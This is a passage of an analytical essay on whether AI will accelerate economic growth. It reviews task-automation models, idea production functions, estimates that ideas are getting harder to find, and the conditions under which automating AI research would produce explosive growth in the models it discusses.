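### Whether AI will leave the same weak links

Even a perfect account of the past would not be enough to predict what AI will do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers Jones and Tonetti's work a reasonable way to measure past automation but notes that their model contains nothing specific to AI. Coey was responding to an early version of their work, which projected output only 4% higher by 2040.

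One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies direct their research at whatever is most profitable. Scarce tasks earn high pay, so automating them can be very profitable. But this incentive also existed in the past, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes firms' response to it. There is reason to expect a faster rate only if the incentive is growing or AI makes it easier to act on. Both are possible. The incentive could grow because a larger share of spending goes to scarce tasks as other tasks become cheap.

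Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside people and machines. Companies could produce them by investing, as they do machines, but each could do many kinds of work, as people can. This would change how long tasks stay scarce, because a company would no longer need to develop a separate machine for each one, but it would not change σ.

Another of Coey's suggestions concerns tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assume that a computer never makes a person better at a task the person still does. But a diagnosis from an AI system may help an electrician rewire a house faster. Such help is especially valuable in a weak link. Once everything else is plentiful, output per person can grow only as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If AI tools raised that rate to 2%, long-run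 growth would be four times as fast, even if machines took over no more tasks.

Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably keep doing for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth rates.

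That seems right about the source of the disagreement, but not about σ. If machines could do everything, output would still depend on whatever remained scarce, which Bayesian Investor expects to be things like energy. The value of σ would then determine how tightly the energy supply limited growth. The case for 2030 is also weak. It relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and assumes that physical work will follow the same trend. Progress in software is weak evidence of how soon factories could build enough robots to do the work of millions of electricians and carers.

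The historical data cannot rule out such a change either, because they end in 2017 for most industries and in 2023 for private business, before AI could do much of the work it does today. Machines did take over human tasks at a fairly steady rate through the arrival of computers and the internet, which is a reason to expect that rate to continue. The share of tasks that people still do would halve in about 41 years if it fell by 1.7% a year, and in about 17 years if it fell by the 4.2% a year that Jones and Tonetti found in the computer industry. In their simulations, growth accelerates gradually at the slower rate and becomes explosive at the faster one.

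## The residual as a stock of ideas produced by research

Jones and Tonetti attribute most past TFP growth to machines that kept improving, but their method doesn't show why the machines improved. In growth models, the improvement usually comes from research. TFP in these models depends on a stock of ideas, A, which includes designs, formulas, software and ways of organising work. Research adds to the stock, and the stock's growth determines how fast TFP grows.

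### Ideas and increasing returns

The economist Paul Romer built research into growth theory in a 1990 paper, starting from the fact that using an idea doesn't use it up. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) quotes Charles Jones making the same point, that only one worker at a time can use a new computer, but an idea "can be used by any number of people at the same time".

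Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains the consequence with the example of a car factory that makes 100 cars a day. If the company builds an identical second factory, it needs twice the workers and machines but can reuse the designs and assembly line layout, so it makes 200 cars a day. If it also employs twice as many engineers, and their extra ideas raise output by 10% in both factories, it makes 220. Doubling every input, including research, therefore more than doubles output.

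These increasing returns conflict with the assumption of perfect competition, under which payments to labour and capital use up all output and leave nothing to pay for research. In Romer's model, whoever owns a new design has a monopoly on the machine built from it and can charge more than the machine costs to make. The profit pays for the research, and other researchers can still learn from the design.

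Since everyone can use the same idea at once, income per person depends on the total number of ideas rather than the number per person. A larger population can support more researchers, whose discoveries benefit everyone in it.

### The idea production function

Most models of research use some version of this equation:

dA/dt = ν · R^λ · A^φ

Here dA/dt is the yearly addition to the stock of ideas, R is research input (the effective quantity of labour, machines and materials devoted to research) and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is the percentage by which new ideas increase when research input rises by 1%. Doubling research input doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for example because some teams make the same discovery.

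The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help, as when engineers use today's computers to design better chips. It is negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas and the remaining ones take more work. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = ν · R^λ · A^(φ − 1)

Romer set both exponents to 1, which removes A from the growth rate. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Romer knew a larger stock of ideas might make discovery harder, but saw "no evidence from recent history" that it did.

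In 1995 Charles Jones objected that the number of American researchers had risen substantially while economic growth had stayed roughly constant. His solution was a φ below 1. Each increase in A then lowers the growth rate that a given amount of research can sustain. Writing the last equation in growth rates shows how g itself changes:

growth of g = λ · (growth of R) − (1 − φ) · g

Growth is steady when the two terms on the right are equal, which gives:

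g = λ/(1 − φ) · (growth of R)

Growth slows down if g is above this level, because the second term is then larger, and speeds up if g is below it. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, research input growing by 2% a year sustains growth in ideas of 4% a year. Old ideas help produce new ones in this example, but not enough to sustain growth unless research input keeps growing.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research causes growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research input increases, which depends on population growth if only people can do research. A policy that doubles the share of the workforce in research raises the level of TFP, but growth then returns to its old rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about higher saving and more efficient research. It also shows that periods of high and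 low innovation can alternate if φ is negative enough and old ideas become obsolete, but it presents this as a theoretical stress test rather than a description of any real economy.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

The best-known estimate of φ comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

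| Field | Progress | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | steady, 35% a year | up 18-fold |
| Yields of major American crops, 1969–2009 | steady, 1.5% a year | up 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
| American economy since the 1930s | slower TFP growth | up 20-fold |

Research productivity in computer chips fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years. For the whole economy, assuming λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is 3.1, so research input has to grow about three times as fast as TFP. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is then 1/3.1, or 0.32.

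Korinek and colleagues convert this estimate for their own model. They measure ideas by their effect on labour's productivity, so a 1% increase in ideas raises TFP by only 0.6%, labour's share of income. They also measure research input by its cost in goods. As ideas raise wages, the same budget pays for fewer researchers, which adds 1 to the exponent. The exponent is therefore 0.6 × 3.1 + 1 = 2.86, which gives a ratio of about 0.35.

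Either ratio implies that TFP growth would be hard to sustain without AI. To keep TFP growing by 1% a year without it, Korinek and colleagues have to assume that research spending rises from 3.5% of GDP in 2024 to 4.1% in 2030. If the share kept growing at that rate, research would take up all of GDP in about 120 years. If the share stopped rising and the labour force grew at their assumed rate of 0.33% a year, their equations would give long-run TFP growth of only about 0.1% a year. The "no AI" baseline in a forecast may therefore be too optimistic over several decades, even if it is reasonable for the next few years.

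### Three paths for research input

AI could relax this limit by doing research that otherwise requires people. How much faster ideas would grow depends on whether research input makes a single jump or keeps rising. Suppose λ = 1, 1 − φ = 2.86 and ideas grow by 1% a year at first. If N is the total research done since the start, measured in years of research at the starting level, the equation has a simple solution:

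A = (1 + 0.0286 · N)^0.35

The stock of ideas starts at 1. If research input jumps tenfold and stays there, the next ten years add as much research as 100 years at the old level. The stock reaches 3.86^0.35, or about 1.6, a 60% increase compared with 9% without the jump. Growth in ideas starts at 10% a year, falls to 2.6% after ten years, and is back to 1% after about 31 years.

That comparison holds research constant after the jump. Suppose instead that research was already growing by 2.86% a year, just enough to keep ideas growing by 1%, and that AI makes research in every later year ten times what it would otherwise have been. The stock of ideas is then about 51% above its old path after ten years and 106% above it after fifty. It eventually approaches 10^0.35, or about 2.2, times the old path, and its growth returns to 1% a year.

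A third possibility is that research input grows by 25% a year (compounded continuously) with no initial jump. Growth in ideas then approaches 0.35 × 25%, or nearly 9% a year.

| Research input | Growth of ideas at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run | Stock after 10 years (start = 1) | Stock after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps tenfold, then stays constant | 10% | 2.6% | 1.5% | falls towards 0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
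| Jumps tenfold, then grows 2.86% a year | 10% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Grows 25% a year | 1% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 1.3 | 2.7 |

In the first decade, the steady increase produces fewer ideas than either jump, because research input takes about nine years to reach ten times its starting level. By year twenty it has produced more, but this requires almost 150 times the initial research input, which only machines could supply. An estimate of how many researchers AI will soon be worth is therefore of little use for predicting long-run growth unless it also specifies how fast that number will increase afterwards. None of the three paths includes feedback from A to research input, which would occur if new ideas also improved the AI researchers.

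The results hardly change with the original estimate of 3.1, which applies directly to TFP. Ten years after a tenfold jump in the number of researchers, TFP is 58% higher and growing by 2.4% a year. In the long run, TFP is 2.1 times as high. Research growth of 25% a year leads to TFP growth of about 8% a year.

The first years depend much more on λ, which can't be estimated from the historical trend. If research and ideas have both grown steadily, only the ratio λ/(1 − φ) can be estimated. A λ of 0.5 with a 1 − φ of 1.43 fits the data as well as the values used here and has the same long-run effects. But growth after a tenfold jump would then start at 3.2% instead of 10%, and the stock would be 30% higher after ten years instead of 60%.

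### Why the effect could be tiny by 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the same equation and find a far smaller effect. By 2030, AI raises the stock of ideas by 0.07% in their modest scenario, 0.20% in the substantial one and 0.61% in the extreme one. The 0.61% increase adds less than 0.4% to TFP, which rises by 13.4% in total.

The main reason is that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research in the model. Research input therefore rises by the same percentage as GDP, which is 32% in the extreme scenario and much less in the others. The growth rate of ideas rises by a similar percentage, but from a low base. If AI makes GDP 5% higher, TFP growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%.

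The additional research also has only a year or two to produce results, because most of the increase in GDP comes after 2027. If research input stayed 32% above its old path permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% higher, but this gain would take decades.

The result therefore depends on the assumption that research expands no faster than the rest of the economy. If research input jumped tenfold in mid-2026, the same equation would put the stock of ideas about 36% above its old path by 2030. Korinek and colleagues justify their caution by noting that research also depends on physical tasks, such as running experiments. That is a good reason to doubt a tenfold jump, but research probably involves more cognitive work than the average job, so AI should increase research by more than it increases GDP.

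They also leave out some feedback between research and automation. In their model, new ideas make people better at every task but don't help machines take over more tasks. Any progress from AI systems that improve AI is already included in the cost savings they assume for each scenario. For these reasons, they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

### Research's share of TFP growth

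All these calculations assume that research is the only cause of TFP growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* calls that assumption unsupported and argues that research explains only about half of the growth.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research paid for by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, when total TFP growth was about 0.8% a year. Public research makes up only a quarter of research spending, but it may bring larger benefits to people who didn't pay for it. Epoch AI cites a study by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens that attributes about a quarter of TFP growth to public research. On these estimates, private and public research together account for about 0.4 points a year.

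Epoch AI attributes much of the TFP growth not explained by research to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. Learning by doing means getting better at a job through practice, as when a shipyard builds its tenth ship in fewer hours than its first. Moving workers and capital to better uses can also raise TFP without any research. But the growth attributed to these other causes is what remains after subtracting an estimate of research's contribution, so Epoch AI's breakdown has a residual of its own. If research benefits other firms more than estimated, that residual is too large.

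Epoch AI also notes that American investment in physical capital is about $5 trillion a year, five times private research spending, and that capital deepening contributed about five times as much to labour productivity growth as research did. This match is weak evidence about the value of research to society because firms choose their research budgets according to their own profits, and much of the benefit goes to others, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

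Another of its figures understates the contribution of research to labour productivity, which grew by 1.9% a year. The 0.4 points from research are about a fifth of that growth, but they exclude the capital deepening that happened only because TFP rose, part of which also depends on research.

The gains in the three paths would be smaller if research caused a smaller share of TFP growth. If research input grew as much as Bloom and colleagues found but caused only half of TFP growth, new ideas must be about twice as hard to find as they estimated. The ratio then falls from 0.35 to about 0.18, and a tenfold jump in research eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 1.5 instead of 2.2.

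AI could also affect the other half of TFP growth. Epoch AI expects AI's largest effect to come from automating ordinary work, since Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. A larger economy would have more production to learn from, which could speed up TFP growth with no increase in formal research. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how strong this effect would be.

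Even the growth that comes from research may depend less on researchers than the models imply. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024) attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to increases in research inputs other than labour, which have grown much faster than the research workforce. If AI increased the thinking done in laboratories tenfold but equipment and materials stayed the same, research input would rise by less than tenfold.

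### Whether ideas or their payoff have become scarcer

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from productivity growth. If farmers were slow to adopt better seeds, for example, crop yields would stagnate and plant breeders would appear to have run out of ideas. Fort and colleagues distinguish slow adoption from a shortage of ideas by counting patents, which they link to Census Bureau records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021.

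Research spending by these firms roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which is the usual evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. So did the number of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. The firms' own research also appears to have become more effective. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was followed by about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s.

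Earlier studies probably reached a different conclusion because of the firms they covered. Among publicly listed companies, patents per research dollar fell, and these companies' share of all patents shrank from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12% as information and professional services firms replaced them. A study limited to manufacturers or listed companies would miss a growing part of American invention.

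Fort and colleagues then examined whether patents still lead to growth. Firms whose stock of patents grows faster also tend to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link has not weakened. The growth that patents don't explain declined, especially after 2002. These correlations don't prove that the patents caused the growth, and many useful ideas are never patented.

One explanation for the missing growth, offered in Asterisk, is that good ideas now raise national TFP by less because the firms that have them don't expand. Asterisk cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found that productivity within the average American firm has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share. Asterisk also reports that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which fits this explanation. Fort and colleagues raise another possibility, that firms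 now gain less from one another's ideas.

Rivalry between firms may also matter. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) found that the effect of research on American manufacturers' productivity grew between 1976 and 2018, but that research results also became obsolete faster and competition between technologies intensified. Research can be profitable for individual firms and still add little to total output if each firm's new product mainly replaces a rival's.

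This evidence weakens the claim that researchers are running out of inventions, but it doesn't resolve the problem with Romer's model. Suppose a fixed research budget always produces 10 patents a year. Those 10 patents add 10% to a stock of 100 but only 1% to a stock of 1,000, so research must still keep increasing to sustain steady percentage growth. Similarly, in Fort's results, the growth predicted from patents stayed fairly constant over the period while research spending tripled.

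If slow adoption and weak competition are holding back TFP, AI could produce many more inventions but raise productivity less than hoped. Semi-endogenous models would not capture this, because they assume that new ideas will raise output as reliably as past ideas did on average.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

Nearly all growth models assume that TFP tends to rise by a constant percentage, so the yearly gains get larger as TFP rises. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP rises by a constant amount instead. According to a summary by NYU Stern, where Philippon teaches, this additive model fits better in every country with suitable data, including the United States over the past 90 years.

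The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts. The official US TFP index rose by an average of about 0.8 points a year between 1950 and 2023. If it keeps rising by that amount, TFP will be 38% higher after fifty years, compared with 76% higher if it keeps growing at the average percentage rate of the same period.

If TFP rises by a constant amount each year, its growth rate falls even if innovation never weakens. A gain of 0.8 points was 1.75% of the index in 1950 but only 0.77% in 2023. The larger base would therefore account for part of the slowdown since the 1970s. The additive model does not explain the timing, though, because it implies a gradual decline in the growth rate rather than a sharp drop after 1973 and a rebound in the mid-1990s.

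In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the additive model with a statistical method that starts by giving it a low probability and updates that probability as data come in. The method still selected the additive model, and professional forecasts also fitted that model better. In their February draft, they claimed strong evidence across countries and periods. In a later version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the international data as consistent with the model.

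Constant additions to the stock of ideas are hard to reconcile with an idea production function whose exponents are fixed. If research input grows by a steady percentage each year, it eventually outpaces any power of a linearly growing stock, so the additions can't stay constant. Either research does not determine the additions, or the exponents change over time.

Philippon also finds breaks in the straight line, with the size of the yearly addition changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like exponential growth over several centuries. The additive model is therefore most useful for forecasts that assume no new break, and AI might cause one. If AI tripled the American addition to about 2.4 points a year, TFP growth would rise from 0.8% to 2.3%. If the addition then stayed at its new size, growth would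 fall to 1.1% after fifty years.

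## When AI automates the research that raises productivity

The three paths for research input took the number of AI researchers as given. But research can improve AI researchers much faster than it can improve human ones. A better chip or training method lets the same budget run more of them, and they can look for the next improvement. The mathematician Irving J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and expected it to end in an "intelligence explosion". The loop could also fade out if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

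### The condition for explosive growth

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research it supplies is proportional to the stock of ideas, so R = c · A for some constant c. The idea production function becomes:

dA/dt = ν · c^λ · A^(λ + φ)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1), which rises with A if λ + φ is above one. For φ below one, that is the same as:

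λ/(1 − φ) > 1

In semi-endogenous models, this ratio is the percentage by which ideas eventually increase when research input rises by 1%. If it is above one, the additional ideas raise research input by more than 1%, so each round of improvement is bigger than the one before. If it is below one, each round is smaller.

Above the threshold, the equation has an explicit solution. Writing ε for λ + φ − 1 and g₀ for the starting growth rate:

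A(t) = A₀ · (1 − ε · g₀ · t)^(−1/ε)

The stock of ideas becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, after 1/(ε · g₀) years. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and starting growth of 10% a year, that takes 20 years:

| Year | Stock of ideas (start = 1) | Growth rate, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 15 | 16 | 40 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 |
| 19 | 400 | 200 |

The economy-wide estimates of the ratio, 0.32 and 0.35, are far below one. With a ratio of 0.35 and λ = 1, ideas still grow at 10% a year at first after a tenfold jump in research, but growth falls to 3.5% after ten years, compared with 2.6% without the feedback. Over those ten years, the stock of ideas grows by 76% with the feedback and 60% without it, so the feedback reduces the slowdown but doesn't prevent it.

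This calculation leaves out a second loop, in which higher output pays for more machines. If people save a constant fraction of income, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − α)%, where α is capital's share of income. Suppose research input depends on both the number of machines and their quality, so that R is proportional to A · K. The condition for explosive growth becomes:

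λ/(1 − φ) · (1 + 1/(1 − α)) > 1

With a capital share of 0.35, a ratio of 0.39 is now enough, but the estimate of 0.32, which applies directly to TFP, still falls short. If automation of ordinary work raised capital's share above about 0.52, even 0.32 would be enough. Growth could then explode even if ideas kept getting harder to find as fast as before. This assumes that capital's share would stay that high however plentiful machines became, which requires an elasticity of substitution of one.

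### Automating some or all of research

In practice, machines will take over research a few tasks at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) divides research into many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. If machines take over some of these tasks and automation then stops, researchers can concentrate on the rest. The stock of ideas grows faster for a while, but if φ is below one, its growth eventually returns to the old rate.

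If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks every year, effective research keeps growing even with a constant number of researchers. The long-run result is:

growth of ideas = (x/(1 − σ) + growth in the number of researchers)/(1 − φ)

Jones and Tonetti estimated an automation rate of 1.7% a year for private business. At that rate, with σ = 0.3 and 1 − φ = 3.1, the stock of ideas grows by about 0.8% a year with no additional researchers. Steady automation could therefore replace population growth as the source of long-run growth, but growth would not accelerate.

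If machines can do every research task, Aghion, Jones and Jones write the production of ideas as dA/dt = K · A^φ, with no human input. For any φ above zero, income becomes infinite in a finite time, even if people still produce all goods. They call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as when machines do all production and TFP keeps rising steadily.

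Growth can explode without full automation if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is 0.5. The feedback then has a strength of 2, twice what an explosion requires. But this value of φ is very favourable. With the φ of about −2.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, the strength would be only 0.32.

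Whether φ would stay so low with AI researchers depends on why ideas have become harder to find. One explanation is that scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might not have this problem. Another explanation is that people have already found the easy ideas. In that case, Aghion, Jones and Jones say, AI may be a better fisherman, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

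They also consider a superintelligence that becomes infinitely capable at cognitive tasks. If physical tasks are essential, output remains finite. The superintelligence could still speed up growth by inventing better ways to do physical work, unless natural laws prevent it. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics allow only small further gains in the efficiency of power stations.

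Weak incentives to invent can also limit growth. A company that expects a rival to replace its product within months has little reason to spend years developing it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models this effect and finds that, under some conditions, automating more research tasks at first leads firms to attempt more radical inventions. Past a certain point, the threat of being overtaken pushes them towards smaller, safer ones. Knowledge can still grow faster because inventions arrive more often, but in some of the paper's simulations its growth eventually slows. Models that make research spending a fixed share of output leave out this effect.

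### A network of research fields

Models with a single stock of ideas leave out large differences between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another. Better chips let AI labs run more AI workers, who can help with research on software, new chips and everything else. These AI workers also help produce ordinary goods, and the extra output pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

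A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Let the quantity of AI labour be the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips, with spending on chips a constant share of output. The condition for explosive growth is then:

r_S · f_S + r_H · f_H + f_Y + r_A · f_A/(1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over, in software research (S), chip research (H), the production of goods and services (Y) and all other research (A). Each r is the ratio λ/(1 − φ) for that field. The formula assumes that the number of people is constant and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one.

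The ratio for chips is very high. In the figures from Bloom and colleagues, research productivity in chips fell only a fifth as fast as chip density grew, so 1 − φ is about 0.2 and the ratio is 5. The ratio for other research is 0.32, or about 0.5 after dividing by labour's share of income. If the ratio for software is 1, the weights are:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Weight in the condition |
|---|---|
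| Chip research | 5 |
| Software research | 1 |
| Production of goods and services | 1 |
| All other research | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 7.5, so AI would have to take over 1/7.5, or about 13%, of the tasks in every sector. Davidson and colleagues also get 13% from their full model, although a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as one in goods production in their model, compared with five times here. They also find that 8% is enough to double long-run growth.

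Uncertainty about software hardly affects this threshold. A software ratio of 0.5 raises it to 14%, and a ratio of 2 lowers it to 12%. The difficulty of chip research matters much more. If improving chips became as hard as improving software is assumed to be, with a ratio of 1, the threshold would rise to 29%. The 13% figure therefore depends on chip research remaining as productive as it has been, but engineers are approaching physical limits on transistor size.

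If AI took over software research completely, software could drive an explosion with the same chips and no contribution from the wider economy, provided the ratio for returns to software research were above 1. With 5% automation everywhere else, the other terms add 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, so a software ratio of 0.68 would be enough.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the date at which output in the model becomes infinite. It can come so soon because AI was already improving very quickly. According to figures cited in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has tripled every year, a continuous growth rate of 110%.

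Under the explosion formula from earlier, the time to reach infinity depends heavily on the starting growth rate. With ε = 0.15, a process that starts by growing at 110% a year reaches infinity in about six years, while TFP that starts by growing at 1% a year takes 667 years.

Even in a simulation like this, the wider economy would change little for most of the six years. If AI can do 5% of labour's tasks and labour receives 65% of income, a thousandfold increase in AI labour directly raises output by only about 25%, and a millionfold increase by 57%. Output rises sharply only when AI labour is extraordinarily plentiful. If σ were 0.3 instead of 1, even infinite AI labour at those tasks would directly raise output by no more than 1.4%.

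Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks of this kind, which they consider important. They also show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They describe their result as a statement about what is possible, and add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

### Simulations based on past automation

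Jones and Tonetti extend their historical model to the future, with σ = 0.3 and a single stock of ideas that improves both machines and people. A constant share of output funds research, and the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is 1/3. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks in both research and production. This raises output, which funds more research.

They run the model with two settings. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The strength of the feedback, Φ, is:

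Φ = λ/(1 − φ) · (θ_L + s/(1 − s) · θ_K)

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36%. For private business, θ_L = 0.5 and θ_K = 4.13, so Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3 = 0.95. In the computer setting, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy improves like computers |
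|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Initial growth of income per person | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Outcome by 2060 | incomes 13% above trend | infinite income, unless people must do some tasks |

In the private business setting, growth approaches 19% a year, but only after a very long time. In 2060, incomes are only 13% above the old trend. If capital keeps pace with output, TFP growth rises from about 1.3% a year to 1.6% by 2075.

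Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last human tasks. Machines may eventually do all of them, come ever closer without finishing, or never be able to do the final 3%. In the distant future, this assumption determines whether growth explodes or is 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Yet in the private business setting, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. Whether AI will ever do everything therefore matters little for a forecast for 2050, unless automation becomes much faster before then than it was in the past.

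Φ in the private business setting is so close to one that raising the long-run capital share from 36% to 38% would push it slightly above one. The actual share in 2023 was 42%. The first few decades would look much the same, though, because weak increasing returns take a long time to build up. By a rough approximation that Jones and Tonetti use, an economy growing by 2% a year with a Φ of 1.1 would take 500 years to explode.

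In May 2026, Jones presented updated simulations of their model, with incomes 15% above trend in 2060 instead of 13%. In the fast setting, simulated growth for 2040 rose from 9.6% to 13%.

### Why one model gives six years and another gives decades

Jones and Tonetti provide a shortcut that shows the influence of two assumptions, the yearly rate x at which machines take over the remaining human tasks and the elasticity σ. In percentages:

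Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3

The 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people and the 3 is initial output growth, including population growth.

| σ | Φ at x = 1.7% a year | Φ at x = 4% a year | x at which growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 2.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 | 1.75% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 | 1.25% |

At σ = 0.3, the past rate of automation is almost exactly at the threshold. That rate is uncertain, and if the true rate was half as high, Φ would be only 0.57. The historical data therefore can't establish which side of the threshold the economy is on, but they suggest that no explosion is near unless automation speeds up a great deal.

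The six-year simulation starts with such a change, as AI takes over all software research at once. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over tasks gradually, at a pace based on decades of history. The simulation also sets σ to 1, so that plenty of AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else.

The other large difference is whether AI has its own stock of ideas. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model, which has a single stock of ideas, cannot represent AI that improves itself. In their model, progress in AI affects research only by raising output across the economy, which then funds more research of every kind. In a model with separate sectors, better software can speed up software research directly, and the acceleration starts from growth of over 100% a year instead of about 1%.

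Coey also doubts that φ and λ will stay the same once AI can search and combine earlier work for scientists. If φ rose from −2 to −1, for example, Φ in the private business setting would increase from 0.95 to 1.43. So far the evidence for such a change is mostly anecdotal, and a higher φ in mathematics or programming would not imply one in materials or medicine.

Jones and Tonetti's slow setting implies that machines won't match people at general work until the 2040s or later, at least a decade later than Bayesian Investor expects. The case for the earlier date is that AI can now transfer what it learns between tasks, and that the remaining work on robots is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. On that view, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation.

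If such robots arrived early, the case for slow growth would be much weaker, but their arrival would not be enough for 30% growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year. If machines did all the work from that starting point, output would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, plus whatever TFP growth added directly. Investment alone could support 30% growth only if people invested a far larger share of output, or if robots became cheap as well as capable enough for each unit of capital to produce 1.75 units of output a year, more than four times the current amount.

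Even very fast progress in software could take a long time to affect the rest of the economy. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles completed a race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Those cars came long before general-purpose AI, so they may be a poor guide to how fast it will spread, but they illustrate how long a working system can take to replace most human drivers.

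An intelligence explosion in software and slow TFP growth could therefore happen in the same decade. Rapid progress in software would produce rapid TFP growth only if AI also sped up physical work, by inventing better machines and building many of them. Davidson and colleagues make the software part of this argument plausible. Their six-year date for the whole economy depends on the much stronger assumption that scarce human and physical work would not limit output.

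### What infinite output means

If output in a growth model becomes infinite on some date, the model's equations must stop describing the economy before then, because no economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Something the equations leave out, such as energy, land or the time it takes to build a factory, would limit output.

The result is still meaningful, because a great deal can happen before ideas reach a physical limit. In the earlier example, ideas became infinite after 20 years. If a physical limit stopped them at 100 times their starting level, they would reach it in year 18, when they were growing by 100% a year. If the limit were only twice the starting level, they would reach it in just under six years, and growth would never exceed about 14% a year. The result's importance therefore depends on how high the limit is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth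 from AI automation*, complain that people who raise physical limits as an objection rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

The date itself deserves less weight because the equations are least reliable in the final years, when nearly all of the predicted growth occurs. These models assume that investment turns into working machines without delay and that a fixed share of output is always invested, however fast the economy changes. At growth of 100% a year, builders would have to double the number of factories and power stations annually, and delays that hardly matter at 2% growth would be among the main limits.

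## How far research speeds up when researchers multiply

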